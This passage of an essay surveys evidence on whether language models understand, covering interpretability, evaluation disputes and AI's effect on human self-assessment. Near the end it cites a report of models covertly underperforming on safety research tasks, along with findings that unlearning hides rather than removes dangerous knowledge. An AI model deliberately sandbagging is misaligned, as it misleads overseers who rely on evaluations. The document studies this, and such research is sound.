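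In one task, the model tried to make small programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code. It received only rough signs of what the processor was doing, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory (a cache miss). In the other task, the model tried to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes to its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step moves the weights. For this task, it received direct measurements of how the training was going.

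An action succeeded if it improved the outcome. An explanation counted as grounded if the measurements changed in the way it implied. (This is a different idea from Harnad's grounding, which connects words to the things they name.)

| Task | Actions that succeeded | Explanations that were grounded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameters | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

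In one compiler problem, the model suggested making the processor handle several numbers at once to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so fewer cache misses can't explain the gain. In a hyperparameter problem, the model correctly identified a new training method as the cause of unstable training. It then capped the size of the training steps, but the network's error on images not used in training rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

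Chacón Sartori thinks the two tasks differ because of how much the model could observe. He defines an observability gap:

gap = 1 − I(O; C) ÷ H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes, and I(O; C) is how much of it the observations remove. If a program could be slow for any of four equally likely reasons, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Measurements that narrow the reasons down to two remove 1 bit, so half the uncertainty remains and the gap is 0.5. He suggests that when the gap is large, the model relies on rules of thumb from its training text, which often work even if it is wrong about the cause, and that when the gap is small, the model can identify the problem but still has to pick a remedy. This is plausible, but he did not vary the gap within a task, and the tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of options.

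Most of the reversal comes from the explanations, whose score rises by 49 points between the two tasks, while the score for actions falls by only 12. The tasks also call for different sorts of explanation. Saying that training is unstable just after the measurements have jumped is little more than describing those measurements, but explaining why a processor ran faster requires guessing at something the model can't observe.

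The automated scoring has problems too. A measurement can change by coincidence, and a correct explanation can involve something that nobody measured. Chacón Sartori thinks the scores for explanations could be off by 10 to 15 points, which is too little to remove the reversal. A follow-up on the compiler task is harder to interpret. Only 33% of actions succeeded when the model could see five earlier rounds, and 20% when it could see ten. The paper does not explain why these figures are so far below 72%. Two tasks are enough to refute the claim that good explanations *always* go with good actions, but too few to show how often one occurs without the other.

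### Does the explanation guide the action?

Chacón Sartori proposes three conditions for crediting a system with understanding. Its reasoning must be coherent, its explanations must be grounded, and its actions must follow from its explanations. Philosophers call this last connection a basing relation. A plumber meets this last condition if she opens a valve to let the air out, but not if she opens it out of habit and mentions the air only when the customer asks.

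The basing condition is the most interesting of the three, but the experiment hardly tests it. Overall percentages don't show whether the grounded explanations went with the successful actions. On the compiler task, the two could have occurred together in as few as 13% of rounds or as many as 41%, in which case every grounded explanation would have come with a successful action. A better test would be to change the explanation and see whether the action changes too. If the model cites cache misses as its reason for picking an instruction, but still picks it after someone convinces it that cache misses are not the problem, they probably weren't the reason for its choice.

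The experiment did not measure coherence either. Chacón Sartori assumed the model's reasoning was coherent because the model had to set it out in a fixed format, but steps that fit the format can still contradict one another.

Understanding also probably does not require all three conditions. Chacón Sartori discusses a master craftsman who knows exactly where to strike the chisel but cannot say why. By his criteria, she lacks both coherence and grounding, so she does not fully understand her craft. Yet she can work a piece of wood unlike any she has worked before, which we would normally count as understanding. Being able to explain is good evidence of understanding in people, but it may not be part of understanding itself.

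### Explaining an answer that someone else supplied

A model's explanation can also depend on whether it already has the answer. In *Can MLLMs Decode the Creative Leap?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on picture puzzles that each hint at a four-character Chinese idiom. One picture contains a strawberry, a monk and some soldiers' helmets. The Chinese word for strawberry begins with the word for grass. The monk suggests wood, because Buddhist monks strike a block called a "wooden fish" while chanting. Combined with the helmets, which suggest soldiers, these clues give an idiom about someone so frightened that every bush and tree looks like an enemy.

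GPT-5.5 solved the puzzle, and the explanation it gave with its answer included both links. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the idiom and asked only for an explanation. GPT-5.5 again identified all three clues, but this time it made the strawberry stand for both grass and wood, left out the link from the monk, and relied on the idiom's usual meaning for the rest. This explanation was fluent but wrong about how the puzzle worked.

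This result comes from one picture and one model, and the study gives no overall score for explanations. It also reports an opposite case, a picture in which a coconut and a mother-in-law stand for an idiom about a leaf that blocks one's view. None of the ten models solved it, even with four idioms to choose from, but the strongest ones could work out how both images connected to the idiom once they had the answer.

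How well a model explains an answer it was given doesn't reliably show whether it could have found that answer itself. Teachers see a similar problem in pupils who can follow a worked solution but can't produce one. Even GPT-5.5's correct explanation doesn't prove that it solved the puzzle that way, since it might have guessed the idiom from the grass and the soldiers and worked out the monk afterwards.

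### Two ways to add

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out how it reached an answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a stored association between them and a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

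When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct way to add the numbers, but it isn't how the model had done it.

The mismatch makes sense given how models learn. Claude learned to describe addition from text by people who carry the 1, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made the right number more likely, and nothing in that process made its description match its method.

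Claude does not know how it adds, but that does not mean it doesn't understand addition. There are 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another but only 100 ways to pair their last digits, so its method lets it handle sums it has never seen. The researchers also found that the model used the same last-digit association, without being asked to add, when it completed a citation by working out the year of publication from the journal's volume number.

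### Grading understanding by its mechanism

If a model's explanations are unreliable, its internal mechanisms may still show how much it understands. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three grades of understanding by what the model has connected.

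| Grade | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A photo of the Golden Gate Bridge and the words "the orange bridge in San Francisco" |
| State of the world | Concepts, through particular facts | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | Sums, through a method for adding |

The evidence for concepts comes from what researchers call features. Each layer of a model contains thousands of artificial neurons, and each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation, for every token. On the most common theory, a feature is a direction in the space of these values, and its strength is

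strength = a · d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where a lists the activations and d gives the direction. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) then has a strength of 5, and one with direction (0.8, −0.6) has a strength of 0. The same two neurons can therefore carry information about several features.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

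The clearest evidence for principled understanding comes from small networks. Some memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones for a long time, then quite suddenly start getting new ones right, which researchers call grokking. The network usually becomes simpler at the same time, which suggests that a rule has replaced a long list of memorised cases. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out one such rule in a network that had learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network treated numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometric formulas such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

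This scheme usefully grades the mechanism behind a particular task rather than the whole model. Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated mechanisms work alongside crude ones in the same model, so a right answer could come from either. Claude's way of adding is itself a mixture of a memorised table of digits and a general method for using it.

The scheme won't persuade Searle, and it can give the highest grade to a model that has learned the wrong rule. Maya's belief that longer decimals are always larger, for example, is compact and connects many cases, but it is false. Finding a rule inside a model shows that the model is not just reproducing memorised answers, but somebody still has to check whether the rule is true.

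### Information that a model does not use

Researchers can easily find information inside a model that the model does not use to produce its answers. They often look for information by training a probe, a small program that predicts something, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, someone watching a film of an outdoor chess game could work out the time of day from the shadows, but that would not mean the players used the shadows to choose their moves.

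For this reason, Hugging Face's *J-Space* says that researchers should identify a representation, show that it affects the answer, and show that the model uses it in different contexts. The standard test for an effect is to change the representation and see whether the output changes as it should. Pfungst did much the same when he put blinders on Hans. If the horse had been doing arithmetic, blocking his view of the questioner would not have affected his answers.

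Holding a feature at ten times its normal maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can control the output, but not how much it does so in ordinary use. Switching the feature off while the model answers normal questions is a better test of that. If the bridge feature does what its name suggests, the model should then get worse at questions about the bridge but stay about as good at questions about other landmarks.

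### Can anyone read a single neuron?

These tests depend on identifying what the parts of a model do, and in late 2026 researchers were arguing about how hard that is. Most had given up on interpreting single neurons years earlier. In a well-known image-recognition network, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated features. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features, and studied its output instead. Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

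In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been mostly unnecessary. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

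Cammarata thinks that many neurons which seem to mix unrelated things grew outwards from one thing. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his view a working hypothesis and says that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job. This weakens the headline figure, because someone who knows the history of the "iy" neuron will see one job with an offshoot, while someone who sees only what it responds to now might count two.

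According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. Researchers were divided over the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed much overall.

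More detailed evidence followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output shows the connection, because in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

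Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's claim but is not the same claim, because a neuron could add unrelated concepts at different times. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread across neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

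The number of neurons involved may be a bigger obstacle to understanding a model than working out what each one means. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine to predict a single token.

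Readable neurons would make it easier to check how a model reaches its answers, but they would not show that it understands anything, since a telephone directory is completely readable and understands nothing. Neurons that are hard to read would not show a lack of understanding either, because nobody can read a person's understanding of inflation from single cells in her brain.

### What behaviour can miss

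Internal evidence is most useful when two mechanisms would give the same answers on a test. Suppose one model has memorised every sum in an exam and another has learned a method. They get the same score, but a researcher who finds the mechanisms can predict which model will fail on new sums. More questions could also reveal the difference, but only if the examiner thought of the right ones. It would be better to know before a model plans surgery or controls machinery.

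A model's internal workings can also reveal knowledge that its answers do not show. Some developers try to make models "unlearn" dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that the models fail questions about it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined several such methods and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Someone who judged these models by their answers alone would think the information had gone.

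But internal evidence can't replace tests of behaviour. The only way to find out whether a mechanism is good at addition is to check which sums it gets right. The mechanism researchers find when a model answers one question may also not be the one the model uses for the next, particularly if Beckmann and Queloz are right that several mechanisms work in parallel.

### Would people pass the same test?

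People also give false accounts of their own reasoning. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose work Chacón Sartori cites, reviewed many examples in 1977. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everybody denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

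An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread notes that people have conscious access to only a small fraction of what their brains are doing at any moment. If we said that a model understands only what it can accurately report doing, the same standard would rule out a lot of human understanding. For example, most English speakers know at once that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" sounds wrong, but very few can say how they know.

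People can probably explain how they reached an answer more accurately when they reason slowly. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying has to keep the 1 in mind until she gets to the tens, so she can usually report that step correctly afterwards. Claude gave its answer without writing any steps, so a fairer comparison would be with a person who just sees that the answer is 95. That person might also describe the school method if asked how she did it.

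When a model writes out its working before it answers, each step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. In an addition, a carried 1 can therefore affect the total, but it may not if the model has already worked out the answer another way. Researchers can test this by changing the carried 1 to a 2 and letting the model continue. If the total changes from 95 to 105, the model was using the written step. If it still writes 95, it either corrected the mistake or was never relying on that step, and researchers would need further tests to tell which.

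## When does a failed test underrate a model?

A student who knows her subject can fail an exam because she is ill, panics, misreads a question or runs out of time. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular test. Cheating can also let a student perform well without being competent.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence so that both terms apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to doubt good results and seldom to doubt bad ones.

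A test often demands something besides the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, there are two ways to test whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is correct and "every child have studied" is not. A researcher can ask the model which sentence is better, or compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models, especially small ones, often score higher with the second method. Like many people, a model can follow a grammatical rule and still be bad at answering questions about grammar.

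A test can underrate a model when it compares the model with people who were better prepared. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old." The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt in 2023, models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

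### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
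| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Depends on the boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The models had to write out every move and could not run programs. Most had a budget of 64,000 tokens. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell and then collapsed to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy collapsed at about eight disks, which take 255 moves. Near the point of collapse, models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers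 to generalizable reasoning".

### Was the format to blame?

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because a boat with three seats can carry at most five pairs across and the Apple team had tested six or more. The team marked every attempt at those puzzles as a failure, so those results don't measure the models' ability. The objection doesn't apply to the smaller puzzles, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

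Lawsen's second objection was that the models lacked room to write out their answers. Each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. In someone else's replication, a model cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before the limit. He suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. That could explain unfinished lists, but not the many wrong moves the Apple team found.

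Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce the program from its training text. The result shows that models can state the method, but not that they can follow it for hundreds of moves, where the Apple team found them failing.

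A better explanation for the sudden collapse is that longer solutions give the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of making m moves without a mistake is pᵐ. At 99% accuracy per move, it would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Its scores would collapse even though its accuracy per move stayed the same. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticise the Apple team for not comparing their results with this calculation.

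A constant error rate per move may not fully explain the failures. Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. If those figures are typical, it made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle.

### Running the puzzles again

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only part of the Hanoi solution at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, and often looped through legal moves without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at about the same size, seven or eight disks, when they had to write the whole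 solution at once.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. That solution takes 197 crossings, but it is simple because one pair can ferry all the others over, a pair at a time. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and three seats, a much shorter puzzle with very few solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

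Khan and colleagues tested how models perform when they can run programs. Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini failed to get five pairs across a river in a boat with three seats, and it sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle, and so did GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Both wrote a program to search the possible positions. Ten people and a boat can be in at most 2,048 arrangements, so the search is easy for a computer.

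GPT-4o and o4-mini differed on a puzzle with 20 pairs and four seats, which has too many arrangements to search. GPT-4o ran a faulty method and presented the result as a solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but the model tested it with a simulation, found the error and switched to moving people in pairs. These were individual conversations, so they don't show how often either model would succeed.

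Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used a separate call to a model for each move, so no call had to deal with a long history. For every move, it collected answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

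1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

If each answer were 99% accurate and a move needed a lead of four votes to be chosen, the system would choose a wrong move about once in 96 million and have a 99% chance of finishing all 20 disks. Without voting, it would have practically no chance. The team found that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough. However, people had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the success was due to the whole system, not just the model.

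The Apple result still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure without tools, even when given the method. That mattered to anyone who wanted to use them that way. But the result is not good evidence of a fundamental barrier to reasoning, because people who understand a procedure also make slips when they repeat it hundreds of times. The Apple team did not give people the same puzzles, so nobody can say whether the models made more slips than people would.

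### Judging models by human methods

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways researchers can be biased towards human standards. The first is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something else in the test may have caused it. The second, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a success because the model did not achieve it the way a person would.

Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with the last digits, and this method is a good test of this second bias. No school teaches it, but on Millière and Rathkopf's view it is a competence, because it works for new sums, while a table of memorised answers would not. They think a method's generality and flexibility matter more than its similarity to human methods.

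One objection is that human thought is the obvious standard for judging models, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start there, but say that likeness to people should not become a requirement. This seems right, because if we define an ability partly by how human brains produce it, no experiment could ever find that ability in a machine.

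A model's defenders can nearly always find something to blame for a failed test, so they need to make a prediction that can be checked if their explanation is to be more than an excuse. For example, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched people at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models' scores dropped. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that an unfamiliar alphabet forces a model to count positions, which it does badly without a program. If counting is the problem, the scores should recover when the model can use a program to count.

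### Right answers by the wrong rule

Critics can object, without insisting on human methods, that a model which gets the right answers by a rule nobody intended may fail when the cases change. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules by scoring models' explanations as well as their answers.

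The test was ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models can receive the grids as pictures or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

In one puzzle, where digits stand for colours, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right by sorting the least common digits by size and choosing the second smallest. In an invented row, 1 4 8, both rules give 4. If the researchers had happened to use 9 for the middle colour, the row would be 1 9 8, and Claude's rule would wrongly give 8.

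The team judged whether each stated rule captured the intended idea, fit the examples using some other pattern, or did not fit the examples. This table shows how often models that could use Python produced a correct grid and how often they stated the intended rule.

| Model | Puzzle shown as | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 76% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60% | 46% |
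| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55% | 57% |
| o3 | Pictures | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pictures | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Pictures | 7% | 14% |

With pictures, the answer grids made all three models look worse at finding the intended ideas than they were. The models often misread the size of a picture's grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could state the right rule and still draw the wrong answer. With text, the answer grids made o3 and Gemini look better at finding the ideas than they were.

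Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced a correct grid, so it is an exception to the paper's general conclusion that accuracy overrates models on text. This is partly because the marking was strict. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2% on text, but 72.5% when Beger and colleagues also accepted correct grids with extra brackets or commas.

The team also checked whether the models' stated rules matched their grids, and the two matched in over 90% of cases. This is reassuring, but it would also happen if a model made up a rule to fit its grid afterwards.

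A preliminary test on similar puzzles gives better evidence that some of these shortcuts matter. The team replaced the digits that stood for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&", and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. This change would not affect a solver who was thinking about colours and shapes. But unusual strings of symbols may be harder for a model to read, so shortcuts might not explain the whole drop.

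A rule that a test's designers didn't intend can still be a good one. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the real concept. But an area is outside a closed shape exactly when one can get from it to the edge without crossing the shape, so the idea behind Gemini's rule is general. Marking it down looks like the bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Claude's rule about the second-smallest digit is not general in this way, because it depends on which digits happened to be used in the coding.

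Testing a model on new cases can show whether its rule is general or accidental. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If correct answers were scattered at random, though, a model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. So on some puzzles the best models probably had a rule that worked on every grid, while on many others they had one that worked only sometimes.

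*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the idea of potemkins to grid puzzles. Models had to use each rule in five ways, including writing it as a program and working backwards from an answer. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests 25 to 52 percentage points less often than they solved the ordinary puzzle. Some of that gap comes from requiring five passes, since a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers also ran most of the models on low reasoning effort and did not measure how well people do, so the study may underrate the models.

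### Comparing like with like

Whether a model appears to outperform people can depend on how the human score is calculated. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports accuracy on ConceptARC of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4. When Beger and colleagues counted only people's first attempts, the human score was 73%. On text, o3 scored 76% on its first attempts, 3 points above this human score but 15 points below the 2023 one.

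The test conditions also differed, since people saw pictures while o3 got its best results from digits. When o3 worked from digits, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. But the team could not classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids, and nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they worked from digits.

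### How to find the cause of a failure

A fair test changes one thing at a time. Suppose an airline wants to know whether a model can apply its refund rules. It tries the model on 50 past cases, and the model gets 28 right. The staff then make these changes in order, keeping each one as they add the next:

| Change | Correct | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 50 | |
| Correct the answer key | 33 of 50 | The key used an old rule |
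| Accept "£120.00" as well as "120" | 37 of 50 | The marking was too strict |
| Let the model use a calendar and calculator | 43 of 50 | It miscounted days |
| Add two worked examples and allow more reasoning | 46 of 50 | The instructions were unclear, or it had answered too quickly |

All four remaining mistakes involve connecting flights. The staff write ten new cases about connecting flights, and the model gets eight wrong. They also test new employees with the same rules, tools, examples and time. If the employees fail the same cases, the rules are probably badly written. If they succeed, the model has probably misunderstood the rule for connecting flights.

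The staff should also check the cases the model got right. They could change one detail that reverses the correct decision, such as whether the airline or the passenger cancelled. If the model gives the same answers as before, it was relying on something other than the refund rules.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on harder tasks in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, which asked models to build working circuits in Minecraft. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 26% of the time. Hints about what it needed to find out, without the answers, raised this to 52.5%, and a helper that ran careful experiments raised it to 64%. So in many of the failures, the model could have built the circuit but had not realised what it needed to learn. The researchers warn that a hint may also prompt a model to explore more, so the gains don't measure separate abilities exactly.

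It also helps to record where an attempt goes wrong. In *LEAD* (2026), models solving the Tower of Hanoi had to write down each move and the resulting position. Picking the wrong move suggests that a model has trouble with the method, but picking the right move and then losing track of the disks does not.

Testers who want to know what a model *can* do should report its best result, along with the prompt, tools and number of attempts behind it. Even that result may underrate the model, because a model may do less than it can, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Most users, however, need to know how often a model succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts can find a solution, but someone who asks it only once will probably not get one.

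## Do people know what they understand after using AI?

People often judge how much they have learned from a chatbot by how clear the subject feels afterwards. That feeling was unreliable before chatbots existed, and AI could make it less reliable by giving people explanations they never have to produce themselves. In some experiments, people who used AI knew less than they thought, while in others they had learned more than they realised.

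### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items. They wrote explanations of four of these, setting out how each step caused the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

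People rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capital cities. Experts and children show it too.

One of their explanations is that people confuse what they can see with what they know. Someone holding a zipper can work out a lot by looking at it, and she may not notice the gaps in her knowledge until she has to explain from memory how it works. People also rarely have to explain things like zippers, whereas they regularly find out whether they can name a capital city.

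The fall in ratings may exaggerate the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" often means "How do I use it?", for instance when somebody is trying to connect a phone to a speaker. A participant who rated her understanding of can openers as 6 may have been rating her ability to use one. If so, asking her to explain the mechanism changed what she was rating as well as the rating she gave. Training participants to use the scale should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

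### Knowledge that is one search away

In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that searching the internet raised people's estimates of their own knowledge. Some participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, and those who had searched rated themselves higher.

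The usual interpretation is that people lose track of where their own knowledge ends and somebody else's begins. In a couple where one partner remembers all the birthdays, the other may feel that she knows them too. Another possibility is that the searchers meant they could explain the topics with the help of a search engine. To check this, the researchers asked people to choose a brain image showing how active their own brain would be while they answered. Those who had searched chose images with more activity. This is an odd measure, but it suggests they were thinking of knowledge in their heads.

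*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that AI will have a similar effect, especially when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. That is a reasonable guess, but the 2015 experiments did not involve AI.

### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on whether people admit ignorance when AI advice is available. The 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about films, such as what colour the turtle is in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model, and in the last experiment the advice appeared without their asking.

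These are the results when nothing depended on being right:

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

In the study's most striking results, "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% and correct answers fell from about 27% to 9%. These results come from different participants, the first from experiment 1b alone and the second from experiments 2 to 4 combined.

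The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. They asked about small visual details that people seldom write about online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong. From experiment 1b onwards, participants saw wrong answers that the researchers had saved earlier. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that people followed bad advice, but it doesn't measure how AI affects accuracy in general. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on every question except the hardest. If participants had received those models' answers and followed them as readily, they would probably have done better than people without AI.

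The accuracy figures rule out the harmless explanation that people used AI only for questions they would otherwise have skipped. If they had, they would have got just as many right as the group without it. They got far fewer right, so some must have dropped a correct answer, or never tried to remember one, because the model gave a different answer.

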